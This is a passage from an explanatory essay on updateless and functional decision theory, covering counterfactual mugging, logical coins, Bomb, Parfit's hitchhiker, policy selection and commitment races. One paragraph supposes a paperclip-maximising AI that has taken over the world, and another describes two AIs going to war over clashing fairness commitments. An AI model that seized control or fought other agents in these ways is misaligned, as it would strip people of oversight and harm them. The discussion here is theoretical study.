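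| All are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one you are in | Before any observation, no world seems likelier than another, yet the weights can't all be equal |
| Worlds are real to different degrees | The degrees seem arbitrary |
| All are real, and the weights are how much you care about each | The weights seem arbitrary, but perhaps values are allowed to be |

Dai leaned towards the last reading because arbitrariness is least troubling under it. That reading also explains why an updateless agent still gives heads the same weight after seeing the coin land tails.

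A commenter replied that if weights are a matter of taste, we might as well care only about worlds in which everything turns out the way we want. Dai answered that people don't have such preferences. If someone convinced you that all possible worlds are real, you probably still wouldn't spend all your money on lottery tickets for the sake of the worlds in which you win, which suggests that you already care more about simple, orderly worlds. This plausibly describes people, but it wouldn't persuade someone who did care only about the worlds that turn out the way they want.

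Another critic of Nesov's example argued that A can't produce anything of value to B in a world where B doesn't exist. Nesov answered that people care about worlds they are absent from. For example, hardly anyone would accept a penny a day for life in exchange for the eternal torture of everyone else after their death. But the torture example doesn't show that you should still care about the heads world once the coin has landed tails, because the world after your death, unlike the heads world, will be actual.

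Nesov applied the idea to an AI that wants only paperclips and has taken over the world. The AI might notice that people once had a fair chance of building an AI with human values instead. If that other AI would have made some paperclips for it, the paperclip maximiser might spare some resources for humanity in return. Critics objected that there are vastly more possible AIs than these two, and that if you look far enough back, humans might never have evolved. Nesov replied that most of the alternatives might average out to nothing specific, while the AI that people had nearly built would be easier to identify because it shared the paperclip maximiser's recent history. The size of humanity's share would still depend on how far back the paperclip maximiser looks, which its prior has to determine.

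Cotton-Barratt also suggested that imagining a trade with someone in another world might be a practical way to find rules that work well among real people. Ann can't calculate all the effects of every possible rule about floods, but she can quickly ask what she would want from Ben if the flood had hit her instead. If her real neighbours reason similarly, they will all be better off over the years. One commenter gave the example of helping a friend in trouble. You help because you imagine your friend would have helped you if your positions had been reversed, and what you imagine is a good guide to what your friend will do when you are in trouble.

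On this view, nobody trades with an imaginary person, because real people make all the payments. The benefits are ordinary, so they disappear when there is no later occasion and nobody else learns what you did. The view explains why a habit of paying might be useful, but it doesn't explain what Ann gains for her $100 if she and Ben are about to part for ever.

### Preferences over mathematical structures

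In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai greatly expanded the range of worlds an agent might care about. The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed that every mathematical structure exists physically, and he calls the collection of these structures the Level 4 multiverse. Dai suggested giving an agent preferences over all of them, perhaps as a utility function over combinations of sentences in set theory. The agent would then try to make mathematics, or at least the parts that depend on its decisions and that it can reason about, as good as possible by its own standards.

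Dai thought this should be the default setting for a general decision theory. We can't rule out that Tegmark is right, and even if he is wrong, we might have preferences about mathematical structures that don't physically exist. The proposal therefore works whether other worlds are real or merely possible.

Most of mathematics doesn't depend on anyone's decision. One possible exception is the output of a short program that runs every possible program, a few steps at a time, and writes down every step. Like Slepnev's world program, this program takes no input. If some program computes a world with you in it, what you eat for breakfast appears somewhere in the output. You control that part of the output in Nesov's sense, although the short program doesn't mention you.

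An agent with such broad preferences can't dismiss strange possibilities as improbable. For example, some mathematical structure contains someone exactly like you whose teacup is about to turn into a pheasant. Dai's agent can still bet heavily against this, because it cares little about structures in which such things happen. Its behaviour therefore depends on how much it cares about each structure. The universal prior gives more weight to structures with shorter descriptions, but the agent must still choose a language, because the length of a description depends on the language it's written in.

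Dai acknowledged that the proposal requires fully general solutions to the theory's two open problems, mathematical uncertainty and the translation of preferences. The proposal also worsens the problem of impossible suppositions, because the agent has to compare whole versions of mathematics, at most one of which is consistent.

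## Whether to pay once you know how the coin fell

An agent can give heads and tails equal weight before the toss and still wonder why heads should count once the coin has landed tails. According to LessWrong's entry on counterfactual mugging, people generally agree that you should commit to paying if you get the chance beforehand. They disagree about whether you should pay without a prior commitment, which is the case Nesov describes. A reason for paying therefore has to apply to someone who has promised nothing and knows they will lose $100 and gain nothing.

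### Reasons for keeping to the earlier policy

*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) discusses why someone who doesn't already follow UDT might act as it recommends. One possible reason is a general commitment. Followers of CDT or EDT can foresee that they will sometimes choose differently from how they would now want to. They can't list those occasions in advance, but they can resolve to act in any problem as they would have wanted to commit to acting, had they known about it. An agent that starts with theory X and makes this resolution becomes "Son of X".

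Son of X pays Omega even if it had never heard of the game. But if Omega approaches you before you have made the resolution, you gain nothing by making it on the spot. The timing of the prediction matters too. Suppose Omega predicts you on Monday, you make the resolution on Tuesday, and Omega asks for the money on Wednesday. Son of CDT refuses, because Tuesday's resolution can't have caused Monday's prediction. Son of EDT can still pay, because the resolution was evidence of what Omega had predicted.

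A second reason to pay is that your later choices should fit your earlier plans. LessWrong's *updateless decision theory* warns that an AI whose plans and choices conflict has an incentive to modify itself, which is risky. That is a good reason to build consistent agents, but it doesn't give an inconsistent agent a reason to pay after tails.

A stronger argument for consistency uses bets that lose money however a coin lands. In *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024), DiGiovanni discusses a pair of bets that Briggs devised in 2010 for the Sleeping Beauty problem. With round numbers, they pay:

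| | Heads, one awakening | Tails, two awakenings |
|---|---|---|
| Bet offered on Sunday, before the toss | +$17 | −$14 |
| Bet offered at each awakening | −$19 | +$6 each time |
| Total if Beauty takes every bet | −$2 | −$2 |

The Sunday bet is worth $1.50 on average, so Beauty takes it. Suppose she follows EDT and is a thirder. When she wakes, she gives tails a probability of two thirds, and she expects to choose the same way at both awakenings. She values the second bet at 2/3 × $12 − 1/3 × $19, or about $1.67, so she takes it too. Together, the bets lose her $2 whichever way the coin lands.

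DiGiovanni replies that Beauty would avoid the loss if she could commit on Sunday to refusing the second bet. If she can't commit, she has to decide when she wakes, and she then has good reason to think that the second bet favours her. The two bets together guarantee a loss, but by then she can no longer choose them as a pair. This reply seems right as far as it goes. The bets give Beauty a reason to commit on Sunday, but if she hasn't committed, they give her no reason to act on Monday as though she had.

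You might also pay because you care what happens on heads. This reason still applies under Nesov's stipulation, since it doesn't depend on anything you did earlier. A follower of EDT can act on it if they think a heads world exists and that their choice is evidence about what happens there. A follower of ordinary CDT can't, because nothing they do on tails causes a payment on heads. But *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* acknowledges that caring about counterfactual worlds is one way to describe being updateless. It gives someone who doesn't already care no reason to pay. The chance that you are Omega's simulation is also still a reason to pay under the stipulation, but only if Omega may mislead simulated people.

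The last reason is that UDT gets better results than its rivals. Followers of CDT get only $1,000 in Newcomb's problem, and followers of EDT pay after the termite letter. Theories that update also need a rule for self-locating beliefs, and the available rules can lead to losses like Beauty's. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* attributes most of the strength of the case for UDT to this last point, but leaves open whether someone could repair the updating theories instead.

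Decision theories are hard to compare by their results without first agreeing on which cases count. Bentham's Bulldog points out that followers of FDT would do badly under a government that tortured people for believing in FDT. A commenter answered that one can invent such a world for any theory, so the comparison should cover only "fair" problems, which don't reward or punish people for the theory they hold. Counterfactual mugging is fair in this sense, but payers still do better than refusers if you average over both sides of the coin and worse if you look only at tails.

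### When Omega asks on both sides

Chris Leong and Slepnev independently suggested a version in which payers do better on either side. Omega tosses a fair coin and asks you for $100 however it lands. It then pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. With a perfect predictor, the four policies give:

| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails |
|---|---|---|
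| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Always refuse | $0 | $0 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 |

Leong used this case to argue against considering only possibilities consistent with what you have observed. Suppose you see heads and treat your policy for tails separately. Refusing then saves you $100 whatever that policy is. You would reason the same way on tails, so you would refuse either way and get nothing. Slepnev couldn't think of a case in which an agent that ignores the other side is certain to do better. An updateless agent would never knowingly choose a policy that does worse than another on both sides, because that policy has lower expected utility whatever probability the agent gives to heads.

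In this version, however, you can pay without caring about the other side of the coin, because the $10,000 arrives in the world you are in. Suppose the coin lands heads, and let q be the amount by which your paying now raises the probability that you would have paid on tails. As in the original mugging, paying is worthwhile if q is more than 0.01. The reasoning is the same as in Newcomb's problem, and a follower of EDT can use it even after updating on the coin.

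A critic put this to Leong, who agreed that paying here doesn't commit anyone to paying in the original. Leong then suggested that Omega ask for $200 on tails instead of $100. People who always pay still gain $9,900 on heads and $9,800 on tails, but the two requests now differ, so you can't assume that you would answer them the same way. An agent that treats its answers as unrelated will refuse both. This strengthens the case for choosing a policy that covers both outcomes, although the person who pays is still the one who receives the prize.

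In the original mugging, neither policy does better however the coin lands, so you can't justify paying by a certain gain. You could create one by betting on the coin beforehand. If you staked $5,050 on tails at even odds and followed the policy of paying, you would gain $4,950 whether the coin landed heads or tails. But anyone who can bet before the toss can also commit to paying before it, and Nesov's agent can do neither.

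### Guaranteed payoffs and the bomb

MacAskill defends refusal with a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs. If you are certain what state the world is in and what utility each act would bring, you should choose the act with the highest utility. You don't need a theory of expected utility in this case, because you have no uncertainty to average over. Under this principle, you should keep the $100 after the coin lands tails.

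In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill uses an example called Bomb to show what violating it can lead to. You must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free, but you can see a live bomb in it that will burn you to death if you take that box. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb there only if she expected you to take the right-hand box. She left a note saying that she did. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases, and you are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't affect your reputation or any later prediction.

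FDT recommends taking the box with the bomb. If your decision function returned "left" in this situation, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and left the box empty, and you would have saved $100. Let D be the amount, in dollars, that you would give up to avoid burning to death. The two policies for someone who sees a bomb cost, on average:

- take the right-hand box: about $100
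- take the left-hand box: D divided by a trillion trillion

Taking the left-hand box is the better policy unless D is more than $100 trillion trillion. That isn't strange when judged beforehand, because people accept far greater risks of death to save $100, for instance by driving to a cheaper shop.

The example depends on what the simulated person sees, which MacAskill leaves open and a commenter asked about. If she sees a bomb, the calculation above applies. But if she sees an empty left-hand box, you do best to take the left-hand box when it is empty and avoid it when it holds a bomb. The predictor then expects you to take the left-hand box and leaves it empty. In the one case in a trillion trillion where the predictor errs, you pay $100 and live. UDT and common sense agree on that reading, so MacAskill needs the simulated person to see a bomb. One can also have the predictor study you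 without a simulation, which removes any chance that you are the simulated person.

Defenders of UDT compare the person facing the bomb to a gambler who made an excellent bet and lost. The loss doesn't show that the bet was bad. But the gambler can't take the money back, whereas the person facing the bomb can still choose the right-hand box. The comparison supports having the policy, but MacAskill objects to carrying it out.

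Demski answered MacAskill that UDT has a clear standard of success, which is expected utility under the prior. MacAskill finds this standard unattractive, and gives the example of someone who used to think they preferred avocado sandwiches but has since learned they prefer hummus. Demski replied that the best policy under the prior is to eat whichever you turn out to like, so meeting the standard doesn't require ignoring what you have learned.

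Demski also thinks anyone who states a decision problem should be able to say how agents come to be in it. For Bomb, that means including all the cases in which the predictor was right, and almost nobody who would take the left-hand box sees a bomb there. This is a sensible way to compare theories over many trials. MacAskill's reader, though, has to choose in a single trial and already knows that the bomb is in the left-hand box. MacAskill sees no reason to judge a choice by how the agent does in worlds she isn't in.

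### Parfit's hitchhiker

Soares denies that people who follow FDT give up guaranteed payoffs. In his notes to Carlsmith, he explains this with a problem called Parfit's hitchhiker. You are dying in a desert with no money on you. A selfish driver who predicts people very well will take you to the city only if he expects you to pay him $10,000 when you get there. He takes you. You are now at a cash machine, and he can't make you pay.

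A follower of CDT keeps the money, and so does a follower of EDT who is sure of having been rescued. An accurate driver foresees this and leaves them both in the desert. MacAskill's principle also seems to favour keeping the money, since you are certainly in the city and $10,000 is certainly at stake. Soares replies that being in the city without paying isn't one of your options if the driver predicted accurately, because accurate drivers don't rescue people who won't pay. On this view, if you imagine refusing, you should imagine having died in the desert.

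He compares this to a problem that reads, "You may have a cookie or a bonk on the head, and you will choose the bonk." Taking the cookie would make the problem's description false, so you can't conclude from it that you would end up with a cookie. The problem also has to specify what happens to people who contradict the description. In the hitchhiker's case, we know that the driver leaves them behind.

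Real drivers make mistakes, and Soares deals with this by splitting the problem in two:

1. If the driver's prediction did not depend on what you would do, you should keep the money. All the theories agree about this.
2. If the prediction did depend on it, refusing means that you were never rescued.
3. All the theories also agree on how to combine the two cases, by weighting each by its probability.

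Any disagreement must therefore be about the second case. Suppose you value your life at $1 million, and let r be the probability that the driver's prediction tracked your choice. Paying costs $10,000 in both cases. Refusing costs r × $1,000,000 on average, so you should pay if r is more than 0.01. The driver's accuracy can be higher than r. If he reasons correctly about you 95 per cent of the time and guesses at random otherwise, he is right 97.5 per cent of the time, but r is 0.95.

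Carlsmith raised an objection that a follower of EDT would make. You can see that you are in the city, so if you now refuse to pay, you will have shown that the driver's prediction didn't track you, and everyone agrees that refusing is fine in that case. Soares answers that this treats the driver's reliability as something you control. The driver's skill settled how well he reasoned about you, so r should stay the same whichever option you consider. Soares adds that agents who reason in Carlsmith's way expect to die in any future desert, and would pay to change themselves beforehand.

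The splitting argument therefore works only if you hold the driver's reliability fixed and let your location vary. EDT instead holds your location fixed, because you have observed it, and lets your estimate of the driver's reliability vary with your choice. Soares's choice has some support, because what you do at a cash machine doesn't change how perceptive the driver is. But as causal theorists understand "do", it can't put you back in the desert either.

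Bomb has the same structure. If the predictor's forecast tracked your choice, you should imagine that the left-hand box would be empty if you took it, even though this contradicts the bomb you can see. If the forecast didn't track your choice, taking that box kills you. Weighting the two cases gives the same threshold for D as before. Someone who accepts Soares's argument in the cash machine case should therefore accept it in Bomb, unless they think no sum of money can be weighed against burning to death.

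### A request that rules nothing out

Omega asks for $100 on tails whether or not you are someone who pays. If you refuse, everything you have observed could still have happened, however accurate Omega is. Applying Soares's split to the tails side gives:

| | Pay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Omega's prediction tracks your choice | −$100 | $0 |
| It doesn't | −$100 | $0 |

Refusing is better in both rows, so it is better however the rows are weighted. Soares argues that hitchhikers should pay because refusing would have changed what had already happened to them. But on tails, refusing changes only what would have happened on heads.

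LessWrong's page on *Counterfactual Mugging* draws a similar distinction. In "all-upside" problems, such as Newcomb's problem and the hitchhiker problem, acting updatelessly gets you a better result in your own situation. In "mixed-upside" problems, such as the mugging, the benefit goes to other possible selves. Leong and Slepnev's version is all-upside by this definition, like Newcomb's problem.

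The case for paying on tails therefore needs a further premise, that you should still give heads its prior weight after learning that it didn't happen. DiGiovanni sees no motivation for this if you haven't committed to paying and have updated on the result, because the world in which the coin landed the other way "simply doesn't exist". DiGiovanni grants that someone may hold as a basic principle that choices should be judged from the prior, and doesn't claim that this is wrong. But that principle supports paying directly, so the examples about bets and deserts add little.

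In *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026), DiGiovanni argues against using verdicts about cases as evidence for a theory. A strong feeling that you should do something amounts to a claim that you have good reasons to do it, so it can help you find those reasons but can't be one of them. By this standard, horror at the bomb doesn't refute FDT, but it draws attention to a principle DiGiovanni finds compelling in its own right, that you should prefer an act if it would certainly have better consequences. The $9,900 in the symmetric mugging draws attention to a different principle, that you should prefer a policy if it does better however the coin lands. This second principle favours neither policy in the original mugging.

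One objection is that strong intuitions may reflect reasons nobody has yet put into words. DiGiovanni thinks such intuitions are weak evidence where we get little feedback on whether they are reliable. The mugging seems to be such a case, because nobody has encountered Omega.

Someone who can't decide between the two views might still pay. If the updateless view is right, the policy of paying is worth $4,950, and if it is wrong, paying wastes $100. If those dollars are comparable, they should pay if they give the updateless view a probability of more than about 2 per cent. This helps a person facing Omega decide what to do, but it doesn't settle which view is correct.

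### Keeping faith with a past self

A proposal from July 2026 starts from the premise critics find most natural, that taking the box with the bomb is a bad decision by ordinary standards, and treats the choice as a matter of loyalty. You make one general commitment today, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. From then on you pay drivers and take the box with the bomb because you won't betray your earlier self, much as you might get up early because you told yourself last night that you would. You don't have to believe that you influence the past or that the heads world is real.

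The loyalty view leads to roughly the same advice as FDT with much weaker philosophical assumptions, and it explains why paying the driver feels like keeping one's word. It resembles MacAskill's own alternative, which judges dispositions and acts separately, as causal theorists often do with Newcomb's problem. But MacAskill still calls the act that follows from the good disposition irrational, whereas the loyalty view has another standard by which the act is correct.

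The person in Nesov's story never made the commitment, so loyalty gives them no reason to pay. One defender of paying tried to give them a reason with an example about trust. Suppose someone would risk great harm to save your life because they trust you to do the same for them, and you can now save theirs by sacrificing your hand. You probably should. But in that example, a real person has relied on you. When the coin lands tails in Nesov's story, no earlier self has relied on you to play Omega's game in a certain way, because none knew about it.

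If a hypothetical commitment were enough to bind you, you would also have to decide which past self's commitment to honour. A commenter on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* imagined someone who plans to become updateless one day and to use the prior they have now. When the day comes, they might reflect that at fifteen they would have made the same plan with the prior they had then, had they known about updatelessness, and wonder why they shouldn't honour that plan instead. DiGiovanni answers that you aren't bound by what a predecessor would have chosen if asked. Another commenter wondered whether anyone would want their ten-year-old self to have had the power to bind them.

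The first commenter also worried that agents that can modify themselves will mostly choose to stop updating, so nearly all agents may end up updateless. It would then be odd, the commenter thought, if the correct way to reason were one that almost no agent used. DiGiovanni doesn't find this odd, because those agents are updateless as a result of their predecessors binding them, and an agent without such predecessors is in a different position.

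### One decision and expected utility

Even if heads keeps its weight, an updateless agent needs a reason to rank policies by expected utility. One of the usual reasons is coherence. Someone whose separate choices don't fit together, like Beauty with her two bets, can be guaranteed to lose money, and consistently maximising expected utility is one way to avoid this. But an updateless agent makes only one decision, the choice of a policy, and then carries it out. According to one argument on LessWrong, there is no second decision for the first to fit with, so the agent's preferences don't need to take the form of expected utility.

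The acts look incoherent on their own because each makes sense only as part of the policy. An observer who saw the agent hand over $100 for nothing, and then walk into a fire to save another $100, couldn't easily tell that it wanted money and wanted to live.

The conclusion is too strong, because not every argument for expected utility concerns a series of choices. One standard axiom holds that if you prefer A to B, you should also prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. This axiom can apply to an agent who chooses a policy once. But if someone rejects it, perhaps because they dislike risk, we can no longer refute them by showing that their later choices would lose them money. Faced with a loss of $100 on tails and a gain of $10,000 on heads, they could give heads and tails equal weight and still choose the policy of refusing.

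## When the agent can work out the coin or the prediction

Omega's coin could have landed heads, so if you pay on tails, you can at least describe a possible world in which you would have collected $10,000. Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaces the coin with a logical coin, a mathematical fact that you don't know at first but could work out.

Omega tells you that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8. Because 8 is even, it asks you for $100. If the digit had been odd, it would have given you $10,000, provided it predicted that you would pay if the digit were even. An even digit corresponds to tails and an odd one to heads. Before you calculate the digit, you might reasonably give each a probability of one half, and the policy of paying is then worth $4,950, as before.

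Once you have calculated the digit, the world in which Omega would have paid you is contradictory. Pi has the same digits in every quantum branch and every part of a multiverse, so there is nowhere that this digit is odd and Omega pays out $10,000. Nesov pointed out that the problem resembles a coin flip again if you treat the choice of digit as random. Omega might have asked about the 10,001st digit, which is 5, without contradiction. But this doesn't help if Omega was always going to ask about the 10,000th.

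### What you would do if the digit were different

Omega can tell a simulated copy of you that an ordinary coin landed tails, and the copy cannot check, but if Omega uses a digit of pi instead, the copy can calculate it. Suppose your rule is to ignore what Omega says, calculate the digit yourself, and pay only if it is odd. If the digit is odd and Omega runs your program unaltered, the copy calculates an odd digit and pays, so Omega rewards you. If the digit is even, you refuse and lose nothing.

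Nesov's Omega prevents this by altering the copy. Wherever the program asks whether the digit is odd, Omega replaces the answer with "no". The results are:

| Rule | Digit is even | Digit is odd, copy unaltered | Digit is odd, copy altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | −$100 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Pay only if you calculate that it is odd | $0 | $10,000 | $0 |

The altered copy doesn't contain a contradiction, because it is just a program that uses a wrong value for one digit. But a commenter asked Nesov what Omega would do if the request depended on whether 0 is even. What you would do if 0 were odd seems to have no objective answer, so the prediction would depend on how someone had programmed Omega, and anyone who knew that program could rewrite themselves to collect the reward. Nesov replied that the two cases differ in degree, because the parity of 0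 affects far more of your thinking than a distant digit of pi does.

Using a distant digit as the coin also has a problem. In a 2023 draft report, quoted in the discussion of *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, Martín Soto explains that there is no principled way to identify which part of a program calculates the digit's parity. If Omega misses a part, the copy may notice that its results disagree and conclude that it is in a simulation.

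Dai suggested treating the case as uncertainty about your own program. When your calculation returns "even", either the digit is even or you are a copy that Omega has altered. You then have the same reason to pay as someone who thinks they might be Omega's simulation, and you don't have to believe that mathematics could have been different. With these prizes, paying is worthwhile if you think there is more than about a 1 per cent chance that you are the altered copy. Someone who is sure that nobody has tampered with them needs a different reason to pay.

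### Whether an impossible world deserves any weight

The main argument for paying is made from a designer's point of view. Suppose you are writing a program that will face Omega, and the program can calculate the digit but you can't. Deciding whether it should pay is the same as deciding whether to accept a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. You should accept unless you are about 99 per cent sure that the digit is even. So you write a program that pays, even though the digit may be as obvious to it as 1 = 1.

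*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) takes this to mean that an agent should act on a "logical prior" inherited from creators who couldn't do the calculation. The agent should pay Omega, but still calculate the digit if someone offers it a straightforward bet on the digit. It would therefore need to use its knowledge of the digit when betting and disregard that knowledge when deciding whether to pay Omega.

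On the opposing view, contradictory worlds should get no weight. An updateless agent may care about a world in which the coin landed heads, because that world is coherent, but there is nothing to care about in a world where an even digit is odd. On this view, the designer made a reasonable bet without knowing the answer, but the program has no reason to honour it once it has worked the answer out.

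An agent would have to know all of mathematics to give zero weight to every contradictory world. A real agent can only remove weight from such a world when it finds the contradiction, which amounts to updating on its own calculations. This makes it dynamically inconsistent, as followers of CDT and EDT are in the original mugging.

The designer's argument is weaker for a digit of pi than for a coin toss. Before a toss, everyone is equally ignorant of the result, so there is a natural prior to go back to. For a digit of pi, a designer too slow to work it out gives "odd" a probability of one half, while one fast enough to find that the digit is even gives "odd" a probability of zero. Anyone who wants the program to act on an earlier state of knowledge has to say how much calculation that state includes.

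### When the agent can predict its predictor

Calculation can also ruin an agent's chances in Newcomb's problem. Gary Drescher described a case, now known as "agent simulates predictor", in which the predictor has much less computing power than the agent. It can't run the agent's program in full, but it understands how the agent makes decisions and knows that the agent has time to simulate it. The reasoning goes like this:

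1. The agent simulates the predictor and learns whether the opaque box is full.
2. Whatever it learns, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, so it takes both.
3. The predictor can follow this argument without running the agent, so it expects two boxes and leaves the opaque box empty.
4. The agent's simulation correctly shows an empty box, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

An agent too slow to simulate the predictor could have taken one box and received $1,000,000. The agent in Drescher's example follows UDT, which is supposed to take one box, but UDT as Dai first described it ignores only what the agent observes. The agent still uses everything it can deduce when it estimates what would follow from each output. Here it deduces the prediction, so it assigns that prediction a probability of 1 whichever output it considers. It has the same information as someone looking into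 a clear box, but it got that information by calculating.

One can build this failure with proof-searching agents by giving the predictor stronger axioms and the agent more time. If the two swap axioms and time limits, the agent can prove that the predictor is right without finding out what it predicts. It then proves that the box is full if and only if it takes one box, so it takes one box and gets the million. The agent in the original setup therefore loses because it works out the prediction before it has settled how its choice and the prediction are connected, not because extra power is harmful in itself.

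In Drescher's case, the agent can do better only by taking one box whatever its simulation shows, or by not running the simulation. The predictor can easily foresee such a simple rule. But the agent has to adopt the rule before it knows the answer, and it can't disregard all calculations, since it needs some to work out that taking one box is the better policy.

### Choosing a policy after a little thought

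A natural remedy is to choose a policy after a small amount of reasoning and use later reasoning to work out which actions it calls for. Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, made this precise with a logical inductor, an algorithm that runs a market in which simulated traders bet on mathematical statements and uses the prices as probabilities. As it runs longer, it proves more statements and its prices improve. The price of "the 10,000th digit of pi is odd" might be about one half after a short run, but a long run determines whether the digit is odd.

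An agent with enough time to run the inductor for n steps does the following:

1. It runs the inductor for a much smaller number of steps, f(n).
2. Using the probabilities it has at that point, it picks the policy with the highest expected utility. Each policy is a program that takes the inductor's later probabilities and returns an action.
3. It runs the inductor for the full n steps.
4. It gives the resulting probabilities to the policy and does what the policy returns.

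The function f sets how early the agent chooses. Demski's example is log(n). With logarithms to base 2, an agent with a million steps would choose its policy after about 20 steps. The agent also explores by occasionally picking a policy at random. The list of policies has to grow slowly, because an agent choosing among many badly estimated policies will tend to pick one it overrates.

In the mugging with a digit of pi, this agent learns to pay, as long as the digit is too hard to work out in f(n) steps. The policy can still use the digit for other purposes, such as a straightforward bet, which was a goal stated in the workshop notes.

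For Drescher's problem, suppose the predictor runs the inductor for g(n) steps and fills the opaque box if it is at least 95 per cent confident that the agent will take one box. The remedy works if f(n) is sufficiently small compared with g(n), and g(n) is less than n. The agent then chooses its policy before it can work out the prediction, and the predictor has time to work out which policy the agent chose. The best policy is to take one box with a probability just above 95 per cent and both boxes the rest of the time. This earns about $1,000,050 on average, because the opaque box is always full and the agent collects the extra $1,000 about one time in twenty.

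Demski also considers an agent whose creator runs it only if she can see that it will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. It will plant them if it chooses its policy before it has worked out that it exists. If its own existence is one of its axioms, it can't choose early enough, because it knows from the start that it exists.

The method fails on the version of Troll Bridge in which the troll punishes exploratory crossings. The early stage of reasoning eventually becomes long enough to find the argument from Löb's theorem that crossing is bad, and from then on the agent crosses only when it explores. Choosing earlier only delays this, because f(n) must keep growing for the agent's policies to improve.

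Demski called policy selection a "dirty trick", because its success depends on choosing f carefully and the theory gives no rule for doing so. If f(n) is too large, the agent already knows the digit or the prediction when it picks a policy. If f(n) is too small, the market's prices are still chaotic and the agent may pick a foolish policy. An agent that pays even on digits that are easy to compute has to choose its policy at a stage when it also takes much stranger mathematical possibilities seriously.

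Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the start and decide then what to do about them. Demski replied that the agent's first beliefs would be too poor for it to recognise one. Richard Ngo suggested adding an earlier stage, f(f(n)), to decide how to use the stage at f(n). Soto answered that extra stages give more protection against learning too much but leave more of the decision to an agent that knows very little, so the question of how fast f should grow remains.

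### Soto's trade-off

Soto (2024) argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that no choice of timing removes this conflict. Suppose you might meet an Omega whose offer depends on the trillionth digit of pi. If you let your actions depend on the digit, you will stop cooperating with the version of you for whom it has the other parity. But knowing the digit may help you in situations you can't foresee. The same conflict can arise for any fact you might calculate.

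Soto argues that you can't avoid the conflict by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use, because the conflict reappears in that second decision. If how you decide depends on everything you have learned, a predictor faces someone who has already updated. If it doesn't depend on what you have learned, you have still made the choice in ignorance.

You can avoid this problem if you know in advance what each fact will be useful for. If the trillionth digit were useful only for answering a quiz show question, you could commit to calculating it there and ignoring it everywhere else. Soto's argument applies to the more usual case, in which you don't know what situations you will face or which facts will matter in them.

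Yudkowsky objected in the comments that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it reacts to each new fact as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said the problem is how the earlier self decides which actions may depend on which facts. The earlier self has to decide this before it has the knowledge that would show whether the decision was good. Soto's answer seems right, and it applies equally to Demski's agent, which keeps reasoning after it picks a policy but can't revise that policy.

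Another commenter proposed a simple rule: update on everything you calculate and on nothing you observe. An agent that followed it would never have a reason to avoid thinking. It would pay when Omega tosses a coin, refuse when Omega uses a digit the agent can calculate, and take both boxes in Drescher's problem. The commenter accepted such losses to avoid the confusion that comes from disregarding logic. Soto doubted that the distinction between calculating and observing is sharp, and that all other agents would respect it. If some of them benefit from deciding before they have done the calculations, an agent that always calculates first may have to adapt to their decisions.

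Soto doesn't claim that the conflict is equally bad everywhere. A researcher who writes as Diffractor has unpublished results in which updateless policies are fairly easy to compute and do well in the long run, assuming that little information harms an agent that learns it. Whether that assumption holds depends largely on which other agents exist and how they respond to what the agent knows.

### Racing to commit

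The conflict is worst when each of two agents can predict the other. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, illustrates it with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose the payoffs are:

| | The other driver swerves | The other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| You swerve | 0 each | You −1, other driver 1 |
| You go straight | You 1, other driver −1 | −10 each |

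In a game of chicken, if you throw your steering wheel out of the window and the other driver sees it, their best response is to swerve. A driver who waits to see what the other does will never crash, but a rival who knows this can safely go straight. Drescher's agent is in a similar position to the driver who waits, because it adapts to the prediction, and the predictor knew it would when making that prediction.

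In a game of Chicken, you can discover that the other driver has committed to going straight just by reasoning about them, without seeing them throw out their steering wheel. Once you know, your best response is to swerve, so you have a reason to commit before you think any further. When each driver commits matters only indirectly, through how much they have worked out about the other by then. Kokotajlo describes becoming updateless as making many commitments at once, which gives agents a reason to do it as early as possible.

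Suppose you expect that if you don't commit now, your rival will, and you will have to swerve and lose 1. If y is the probability that your rival swerves once you have committed, committing is worth

y × 1 − (1 − y) × 10 = 11y − 10

This is better than −1 if y is more than 9/11, or about 0.82. If both drivers start out that confident, both commit and both lose 10. With a little more thought, each might have realized that the other was reasoning the same way, but each had a reason not to think about it.

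Agents that only want to protect themselves can also end up in conflict. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs each resolve early on to punish anyone who makes unfair demands. Their formulas for a fair division differ slightly, so when they meet years later, each regards the other as a bully and they go to war.

Dai had asked a related question about timing in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012). Two parties building an AI together can agree now on how much weight it gives each side's aims, or have it work out the weights later by a bargaining formula. Weights they agree on now will probably look wrong once the AI has calculated what each side could have had. Dai also raised the possibility that they should bargain as though they knew even less than they do.

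One proposed defence against a driver who has committed to going straight is to sometimes go straight yourself. If you do so with probability s, they can expect 1 − 11s. When s is more than 1/11, this is less than the 0 they would get if you both swerved, so they regret the commitment, provided that they foresaw your response. But with s just above 1/11, you expect to lose about 1.8 instead of 1 whenever you meet someone who has committed anyway. Soto accepted that such responses may help in practice, but pointed out that a rival with another idea of fairness might commit to punishing them. The best response again depends on what you believed about others before you thought much about them.

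*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025) argued that resisting this kind of influence is easy, because you can avoid simulating the other side until you have made your own commitment. Within days, its author added a note reporting a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author made the narrower claim that if both sides race and their commitments overlap slightly, the proposed method could keep the overlap from becoming disastrous.

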